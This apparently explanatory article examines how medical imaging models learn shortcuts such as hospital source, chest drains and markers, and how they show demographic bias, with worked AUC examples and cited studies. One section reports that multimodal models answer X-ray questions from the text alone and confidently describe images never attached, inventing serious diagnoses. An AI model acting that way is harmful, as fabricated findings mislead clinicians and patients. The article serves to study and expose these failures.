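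The change may have made matters worse for some of these patients. A radiologist would have had to measure a rejected X-ray by hand, whereas an accepted one comes with an angle that looks as trustworthy as any other. Developers can nearly always reject fewer patients by lowering a threshold or having a network fill in what is missing. To find out whether this helps, they have to test the system on the patients it used to reject and compare its results with manual measurements.

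## Models that learn something other than the finding

A model can give the right answer on a good image without using the finding that the expert looked for. Any feature that predicts the label will lower the loss function during training, whether it is a shadow in the lung or the style of the letter "R" in the corner of the X-ray. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the finding. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital routines and imbalances between groups of patients among the common sources of shortcuts.

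Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. Pneumonia is present in 30% of the patients at the first hospital and 3% at the second. A network learns to recognise which hospital an X-ray comes from and nothing else, so it scores every image from the first hospital 0.30 and every image from the second 0.03. To find the AUC, take every possible pair of one pneumonia image and one healthy image, and count a tie as half:

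| Pneumonia image from | Healthy image from | Number of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Second hospital | 300 × 970 = 291,000 | 1 |
| First hospital | First hospital | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | ½ |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 30 × 970 = 29,100 | ½ |
| Second hospital | First hospital | 30 × 700 = 21,000 | 0 |

AUC = (291,000 + ½ × 239,100) / 551,100 ≈ 0.745

The model gives every image from the same hospital the same score, so its AUC within either hospital is 0.5 and it is useless to the doctors there. Its AUC of nearly 0.75 across the two hospitals can be mistaken for a modest ability to detect pneumonia.

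### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. The reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

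The team trained one network on each of the two larger collections and one on both together, and kept Indiana for external validation:

| AUC by training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model's 0.931 is by far the best figure in the table, but within each hospital that model did about as well as the one trained only on that hospital's images. Most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart, so anyone who relied on the 0.931 would have overestimated how well it detects pneumonia. Training on both collections did no visible harm in Indiana, where the joint model scored highest, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so that result may be chance.

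In another experiment, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because there were so few cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too large to be chance.

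A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left and right, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

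Training a model at a single hospital would not prevent it from learning shortcuts either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error, because the two used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use differences between the machines as a shortcut to predicting pneumonia.

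### Chest drains and hidden subgroups

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The tube is much easier to see on an X-ray than the thin edge of a collapsed lung, and many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found the problem by examining the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no chest drain, then recorded whether each test case had one. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so the network did worse on untreated cases, which can be fatal. The overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated, because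 80% of the cases had a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem *hidden stratification*. One label covers several subgroups that nobody has labelled separately, and a good average hides a bad result in one of them. This can happen even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut. A network for hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases.

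The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 is strong but not conclusive evidence that the network used the drain, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be larger and easier to see. Settling the question would require adding or removing the drain in the image and leaving the rest unchanged.

### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early in the pandemic, dozens of teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many teams had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, as in the two-hospital example but with COVID-19 rates of 100% and 0%. A network can then label all of these images correctly by recognising which source each came from.

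DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. Their positives were 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific articles, and their negatives came from the NIH collection. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Performance also dropped substantially when the researchers trained networks on the Spanish images and tested them on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

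DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excess complexity did not explain it. Some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but a normal X-ray, which would make their images harder to classify, but the drop persisted when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

They then put a left–right marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one, which multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million. The reverse swap divided the odds by about 280. When the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size into the negative image, only four raised the odds more than the marker did. This test used a single pair of images, but it shows directly that the marker itself changed the score. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*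 (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues also found COVID-19 models that were accurate on images from familiar sources and performed poorly on images from new ones.

### Do larger pretrained models still do it?

Newer systems often start from a *foundation model*, a network that developers train on very large, varied collections and then adapt to particular tasks. One might hope that no single hospital's habits would predict much across so much data.

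The results so far are mixed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text. They left its image network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect pneumothorax in the NIH collection. The AUC was 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without, a gap of 0.028. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found a gap of 0.17. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sourget and colleagues in which six models of this type all did better on X-rays with drains.

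Pedersen and colleagues see further signs of shortcuts in how the model's confidence changes from layer to layer. That evidence is weak, because the sharpest rise in confidence distinguished patients with a pneumothorax from patients without one, whether or not they had a drain. The drain labels were also unreliable. Software had produced the labels for the healthy patients, and the team found that three of the five such images it inspected were labeled wrongly.

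*RoentMod* (2025) describes clearer evidence for a different shortcut. RoentMod is a program that edits a chest X-ray to show a chosen abnormality. Its developers used it to test publicly available models, including foundation models, and found that many relied on other diseases as shortcuts for the one in question. A model might raise its score for one disease because the edited image now showed another that often accompanies it. Scale evidently does not stop models from using shortcuts, although the small gap for MedCLIP suggests that a particular shortcut can matter much less in one model than in another.

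### Equal test scores, different models

The hospital shortcut raised the score on the pooled test, so training tended to favor it. A different problem arises when a shortcut and the expert's criterion score equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that have about the same test score but behave differently on other data. For example, a network could learn either of the two rules for severe retinopathy that agreed on 990 of 1,000 photographs, and which one it learns may depend on the random numbers it starts from.

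D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a retinopathy model on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies had similar AUCs on the standard test set of 3,712 photographs. On 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, the AUCs varied more than the smaller sample could easily explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras but markedly different ones for the new camera.

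A second experiment used ten copies of a model for skin conditions. Accuracy varied among the copies more than expected by chance for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not clearly for the others. Because the experiment tested several skin types, this result is only weak evidence of a real difference among the copies.

Developers cannot use the standard test set to choose between such models, because the models differ on images it doesn't contain. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring copy is choosing more or less at random with respect to performance on the new camera. Testing on the new camera would show which copy works best, but only for that camera. Random variation between copies also makes it risky to judge a method by one trained model. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models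 for this reason.

### Answering from the text instead of the image

General-purpose multimodal models, such as the ones behind popular chatbots, accept images and text together, so they can take another kind of shortcut by guessing the answer from the text. If a question mentions a cough and a fever and asks whether the X-ray shows pneumonia, "yes" is a good guess even without the X-ray.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested this with 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The new patient had either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. When the label was the opposite, the model's answer should change. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always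 gives the same answer gets 50%.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed | Correct answers that changed, opposite label | Correct answers that changed, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
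| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed. The first three models used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray no longer supported them. A model that examines every X-ray but reads it badly would also keep many of its answers, so this result doesn't show that they ignored the image half the time.

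Test questions that all have the same answer can hide these failures. On 452 questions in which the finding was always present, the model without images scored 91.8%, higher than any multimodal model that used the images. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

These were open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading commercial models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On six collections of test questions, three of them medical, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images without telling the models. That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On one collection, made up of yes/no questions,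 a model that scored 70% with the images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the commercial models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have got many of the answers from the wording of the questions and answer options, so a high score on this collection is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

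The researchers also asked the models about images that they had never attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time, and the diagnoses they invented tended towards serious disease. If an X-ray failed to upload in a hospital, a model could therefore still write a fluent report on it.

To get a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This discarded about three quarters of the questions, but some of that was luck, since at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions. The filter also lowers the scores of the models used to build it. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions, below the 20% expected from guessing, because the filter had removed every question it answered correctly without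 the image. The filtered scores can help compare the three models but do not measure how well they interpret images.

Training may make models rely even more on text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that reinforcement learning on medical text alone can match or beat training with images, even when the test questions include images. If a model can earn the reward using text alone, training may do little to strengthen its use of the image.

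In a small test of newer systems, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, to seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. Of the 224 answers, 47 (21%) passed, and no system passed more than 8 cases.

In one case, the team deliberately wrote a patient history that conflicted with the image. All seven systems chose the correct option, but three failed because the false history led them to misread the image when explaining their choice. All seven would have passed if only the chosen option had been scored.

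One such case cannot show how often a misleading history causes errors. The surgeon chose the other cases for features likely to defeat pattern matching, so the 21% is not an estimate of everyday accuracy, and the study has no doctors' scores for comparison. Each system answered each case only once, although some gave different answers on different dates. Sharma and colleagues may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept secret, which gives them an interest in the test's reputation. Lotfinia and colleagues' study provides much more evidence about reliance on text, because it changed the image thousands of times while keeping the words constant.

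### Ways of finding a shortcut

The easiest check is to calculate results separately for each hospital. This would have immediately exposed the shortcut in the two-hospital model, and in Zech's study it gave 0.805 and 0.733 instead of the pooled 0.931. But it catches only shortcuts that differ between hospitals. All the hospitals use chest drains, so the pneumothorax network could still score well at each one. Small hospitals may also have too few cases for a useful estimate.

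To detect shortcuts within a hospital, somebody has to define the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, which is slow and misses whatever they didn't think of. They can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains, but a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to notice. The third way is to have a program group images that the network represents similarly. This worked well on the pneumothorax cases, where drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the groups hardly differed in the features that mattered.

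*Heat maps* colour the parts of an image that most influenced the score. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps often highlighted the markers and the edges of the X-ray, so the team suspected these features first. A heat map shows which areas influenced the score but not what the network detected there. If the lungs are highlighted, the network may have used the disease or the texture that a particular scanner gives to lung tissue.

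A more direct test is masking, which means blacking out the region with the finding to see whether the answer changes. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, this changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the correct answers of the three multimodal models that used the image. A black rectangle could change answers simply because it is unusual, so the researchers also masked an equally large area elsewhere. Masking a far corner changed 3% to 10% of the answers, and masking a matching position, usually on the other side of the chest, changed 10% to 15%. The matching position is a fairer comparison for most findings, but not for fluid in the lungs, which is often on both sides, so the second mask can hide real evidence.

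Masking and swapping can also give conflicting results. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, a model that received only images followed the label of a swapped X-ray more closely than any other system, yet masking the finding changed just 6.3% of its correct answers. The model may have relied on something outside the marked region that usually accompanies the disease, or the radiologist's box may not have contained all the evidence, and masking alone cannot show which.

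A *counterfactual image* shows the same patient with one thing changed. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It altered the lungs, as real disease would, but also the markers and the image borders. Such a generator learns every difference between the two collections, so its images show features a classifier could use, but the classifier may not use all of them. The classifiers usually changed their answers for the altered images, but because several things had changed at once, nobody could tell which one was responsible. Swapping only the marker isolates its effect, but someone has to suspect the marker first.

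External validation may also fail to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is linked to the disease at both sets of hospitals, using it as a shortcut will raise the external score too.

### Balancing the data and protecting the worst group

If the hospital predicts the disease, developers can give both hospitals the same disease rate in training. In the two-hospital example, lowering the first hospital's rate to 3% by discarding images would remove 278 of its 300 pneumonia cases. Developers could instead keep every image and change how much each one counts in the loss. To bring both hospitals to the overall rate of 16.5%, each pneumonia image from the first would count 0.55 times and each one from the second 5.5 times. Each of the second hospital's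 30 pneumonia images would then have ten times the influence of one from the first, which would also magnify the effect of any wrong label among them.

Balancing worked in Zech's experiment in that the pooled test then accurately predicted performance at Indiana. But it removes only the imbalances developers know about, and it fails completely when one source has no cases, because there are no images to reweight. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, told the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021), that existing remedies do not work when the data source and the disease coincide perfectly.

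*Group-robust training* changes the target. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, while GroupDRO, the standard method of this kind, lowers the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Suppose 80% of pneumothorax cases have a drain, and compare two models:

| | Loss with drain | Loss without drain | Average loss | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, relies on the drain | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
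| Model B, relies on the lung | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Ordinary training selects A, while GroupDRO selects B, which gives worse results for the majority. That tradeoff is well worth making here because those patients are already being treated.

GroupDRO needs labels showing which images have a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that hospitals often lack the records needed to define such groups, and describes methods that need fewer group labels. One of them, JTT, gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a first model to classify. This may help with untreated pneumothorax, but wrongly labelled images are also hard to classify, so JTT can give labelling mistakes more influence. Automatic label cleaning, as in the PANDA challenge, has the opposite risk of discarding rare cases.

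Developers can also add counterfactual images to the training data. RoentMod's developers report that this removed the models' reliance on other diseases and could improve the models. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images the same way as images of the patients the hospital will use the system on. They also suggest labels closer to the finding, such as a score for how severely COVID-19 has affected the lungs. Even their better-matched Spanish data contained shortcuts, so careful collection reduces the need for the other checks but doesn't replace them.

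### Whether a stable shortcut does any harm

Some shortcuts contain true information. A patient at the first hospital in the example is ten times as likely to have pneumonia as a patient at the second, and a sensible doctor who worked at both would take that into account. As long as the rates stay the same, a model that does so will give better probabilities across the two hospitals than one trained to ignore the difference. On this view, developers should worry only about shortcuts that might stop being accurate.

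Zech and colleagues accept that a model that relies on common medical practice may work equally well at new hospitals, but they doubt that it would be of much use. The best example is the chest drain, which doctors everywhere use to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A model that relied on seeing the drain could pass external validation at one hospital after another, but it would miss patients who arrive at an emergency department with a collapsed lung and have not yet been treated.

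Staff use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to travel to the radiology department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A model that raises its pneumonia score for portable images may therefore be right more often, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows how ill the patient is. If she treats the high score as new evidence from the lungs, she counts the severity of the patient's illness twice.

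## Expert rules that suit some groups of patients less well

A network that avoids every shortcut and reproduces its labels perfectly can still fail some patients, because the labels may be less valid for them. The experts' rule may leave out a feature that matters more in one group than in another. Or the rule may be sound, but doctors may have missed disease more often in some groups, so that more patients with disease were labelled healthy. Testing the model against labels from the same source cannot reveal either problem, because those labels contain the same errors the model learned.

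### Knee pain that the standard grade does not explain

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). The main signs are bony spurs and narrowing of the gap between the bones. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in white British populations and published it in 1957.

Clinicians' grades are only loosely related to pain. In *Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation*, a study of 359 people aged 71 to 80 from one English county, these grades predicted pain and impaired function with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.70. A neural network's grades did about as well in women, so automating the grading did not remove this weakness.

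In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same severity grade. Researchers had tended to attribute the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The explanation matters for treatment because surgery and physical therapy can help only with causes inside the knee.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested it by training a network on the patients' own pain scores instead of relying on the grade. They used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The patients had rated each knee from 0 to 100, where a lower score means worse pain. The loss function was

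loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (feature − predicted feature)²

The second term, weighted by λ, covers 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. It steers the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, but pain remains the main target.

On 1,295 patients outside the training data, the team then fitted the equation

pain = a + b × (1 if Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity

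Here b is the average difference in pain between Black and other patients whose knees look equally bad. The size of b depends on how one measures severity:

| Difference in pain score between groups | No adjustment for severity | Same Kellgren–Lawrence grade | Same network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Income below $50,000 and above | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
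| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The standard grade accounts for 9% of the racial difference and the network's score for 43%. The finer scale of the network's score does not explain this gap. When the researchers converted the score into five grades, with the same number of knees in each grade as on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, it still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial difference as the standard grade did. The two sets of grades matched for only 49% of knees.

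The choice of measure could affect who gets a knee replacement. If surgeons considered operating on knees with severe pain and a grade of 3 or more, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify under the standard grade and 22% under the network's. Pierson and colleagues simulated this rule and did not observe surgeons' decisions, and nobody knows whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

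### Does the pain come from the knee?

Kelli Allen, a professor of rheumatology, objects in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that no way of scoring an X-ray will ever match a person's pain perfectly. The network's results support her point, since its score explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the standard grade. Most of the variation therefore has causes that neither measure captures.

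Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained a separate pain model on X-rays from the same research project and explained 14%. Their model flagged 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0. At a similar pain cutoff, however, its sensitivity was only 62% and its specificity 61% across all knees, so it would be a poor guide to any one patient's pain.

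Jure Leskovec, one of Pierson's co-authors, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that "the pain is in the knee". That is partly right for the racial difference in pain. A measure can predict individuals badly and still account for much of the difference between two group averages. Sex, for example, predicts a person's height only roughly but accounts for most of the difference in average height between men and women. But 57% of the racial difference remains unexplained, and it could come from stress, damage that X-rays do not show, or something else.

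A more troubling possibility is that the network recognised the patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients. Its score would then account for the difference in pain statistically, even if the network had detected nothing wrong in the knee. Pierson and colleagues reply that the score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and that it predicted pain better than the standard grade within each racial and socioeconomic group. These results show that the network learned something about knees, but not that this knowledge accounts for all of the 43%.

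In a more informative experiment, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the standard grade did, or roughly a fifth of the total. That share is hard to explain by the network recognizing race. Networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much as the standard grade, on average. The researchers attribute the extra gain to signs of disease that are more common in Black patients, but some of it may come from the network recognizing race.

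The result also held across the project's five recruitment sites. When the team trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, its score accounted for an average of 31% of the racial difference, compared with 7% for the grade. Nobody has yet identified the features the network uses, so radiologists cannot add them to the scale.

### Under-diagnosis on chest X-rays

Doctors may have missed disease on chest X-rays more often in some groups, and models trained on their reports may do the same. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three large American collections, separately and combined. They measured how often a network predicted "no finding" for a patient labelled as having disease.

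In the MIMIC-CXR collection, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often worse for patients in two of these groups; Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH collection, the pattern for sex and age was reversed, and rates were highest in men and in people over 80, but the test set had few of the oldest patients.

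The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that this points to selective under-diagnosis, because a network that was simply worse at reading these patients' X-rays would make more mistakes of both kinds.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, answer that different disease rates would produce the same pattern. In the CheXpert collection, 9% of Black women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 21% of those under 40. If an unclear X-ray has an appearance three times as likely in a healthy person as in a sick one, Bayes' rule gives a 23% probability that the patient is healthy if she is from the older group and 44% if she is from the younger. With a threshold of 30% for "no finding", a network that can distinguish the two age groups will classify the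 older woman as ill and the younger one as healthy. Across many patients, the younger group will have more missed disease and fewer false alarms, even if every label is correct.

Label errors would distort the test in a different way. Suppose 100 patients in one group are ill, but their doctors recorded 20 of them as healthy:

| | Patients it calls ill | Errors against the recorded labels | Real errors |
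|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the doctors | 80 | 0 | 20 missed |
| Model that recognises the disease | 100 | 20 "false alarms" | 0 |

The biased model gets a perfect score, and the better one appears to raise false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore conclude that such a test cannot establish whether a model is fair unless one knows how the labels went wrong. Correct answers marked as false alarms would make a group look over-diagnosed, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found under-diagnosis in their 2021 study, so mislabelled test images alone are a poor explanation for their result. Different disease rates explain the direction better, though doctors may also have missed disease. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, likewise warn against attributing a difference to group membership before ruling out other causes.

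Developers can correct for disease rates by reweighting the training data or moving thresholds, but Bernhardt and colleagues think that experts may have to relabel the images to fix systematic label errors.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) tests whether label noise explains the gaps between groups by comparing how often radiologists disagreed in each. The rates were similar, at 9.3% for men, 9.6% for white patients and 8.8% for young patients, so the paper infers that label noise is probably not a major cause. But disagreement rates cannot reveal a disease that radiologists all tend to overlook in women.

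### Different thresholds or worse reading?

A much larger comparison supports the view that thresholds are a big part of the problem. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine existing image networks with 13 findings. For each model, they compared racial groups by AUC, which measures how well the model ranks X-rays, and by false positive rate, the share of healthy X-rays it flags, using the same threshold for every group.

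| Models with a significant racial difference | AUC | False positive rate | Median difference in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals with race data pooled | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 21 per 100 healthy X-rays |
| MIMIC-CXR hospital only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 per 100 |
| CheXpert hospital only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 per 100 |

Here "healthy" means without the particular finding. In the first row, it is easy to mistake a difference between hospitals for one between races, because all the Hispanic test patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients came from the other.

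Within each hospital, the models ranked patients about equally well in every group, but their scores were higher overall in some groups than in others. Moving a threshold can correct this difference in scores without retraining. These results do not prove that the ranking was equal, because a typical test could have detected only a difference in AUC of at least about 0.08 in the first hospital and 0.065 in the second. Because the labels come from radiologists' reports, the test also could not show whether radiologists had missed disease more often in one group.

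Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out three problems with setting separate thresholds for each race: thresholds for small groups are unreliable, combining race with sex and age multiplies the number of thresholds, and people do not always report their race consistently. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a less contentious approach by Lotter, who narrowed a racial difference in under-diagnosis by setting thresholds for each X-ray view.

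### Vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from X-rays paired with reports, without a fixed list of disease labels. They may avoid some labelling errors this way, but the reports still come from the same doctors. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On one of these, MIMIC-CXR, the model wrongly answered "no finding" more often for women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40, much as the older networks had.

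The paper's comparison of the model with radiologists is new. On 666 CheXpert images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, but the difference in missed disease between groups was larger for the model. The paper reports p-values below 10⁻⁹⁰ for this, which 666 images can hardly justify. If the test set had the same mix of patients as the whole collection, only about 36 images would show Black patients, and fewer still would show Black patients with any given disease. It is plausible that the difference between groups is larger for the model, but how much larger is uncertain.

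A broader check on the Spanish collection covered 48 findings. The rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some of these figures are based on few cases. The largest difference between men and women, 24 points for multiple nodules, comes from 102 images.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the patient's group to the prompt, as in "the female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps between groups for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. Conventional training on disease labels did not clearly improve on CheXzero. It produced larger gaps on MIMIC-CXR but generally smaller ones on the other four collections.

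Models that write reports may have a similar problem. *FairLLaVA* (2026) shows examples in which one such model, LLaVA-Rad, includes an important finding in the report for a patient from one group but omits the same finding for a patient from another. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Race in the pixels, and fairness at a new hospital

A network can use a patient's race only if it can detect race in the image. Networks can do this with chest X-rays, although radiologists cannot. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from the images alone. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, which discusses the work, notes that the predictions succeeded with several kinds of scan and on patients from other sources. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain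 the result. The networks could predict race from any region of the image, and even from images too degraded for a person to recognise as medical scans.

Hiding the race field in the patient's record therefore does not hide race from the model, though a model for pneumonia may not use it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images, and found that disease models did use demographic information as a shortcut. Training methods that discouraged this reduced the differences between groups at the original hospital with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals.

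Suppose young patients at one hospital are mostly healthy, and training adjusts a model until its error rates there match across ages. At a second hospital where many young patients have tuberculosis, the same adjustment may be too large or in the wrong direction. The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) suggests that monitoring a model in use may be more useful than any guarantee given beforehand.

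Yang and colleagues also found that the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals, so developers could select models on that basis. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this approach is less dependable. The study kept a large X-ray network fixed and trained small disease classifiers on the output of different layers. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 against about 0.95 for the late layers, yet classifiers built on the early layers had the largest performance differences between groups. All the images came from one hospital, so this does not contradict the earlier result about new hospitals. But it shows that developers cannot infer fairness from how little a model encodes race, and have to measure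 the errors in each group.

Editing demographic cues out of the image has so far done little to reduce differences in performance between patient groups. In *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), it reduced the difference in AUC between the sexes from 0.031 to 0.026 and left the difference between age groups unchanged.

### When experts change the rule

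A rule can also become outdated when experts revise it, as happened with the Gleason system for prostate cancer. Some tumours contain cribriform glands, which are sheets of cancer cells with round holes in them. Pathologists used to assign the small, regular ones to pattern 3. At a 2014 conference, the International Society of Urological Pathology assigned all cribriform glands to pattern 4, because patients who have them tend to do worse.

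For example, a biopsy that is 70% ordinary pattern 3 and 30% small cribriform glands scored 3+3 (grade 1) under the old rule but scores 3+4 (grade 2) under the new one. Doctors often monitor a grade 1 cancer without treating it, so the new rule could change the patient's care even though the tissue is the same.

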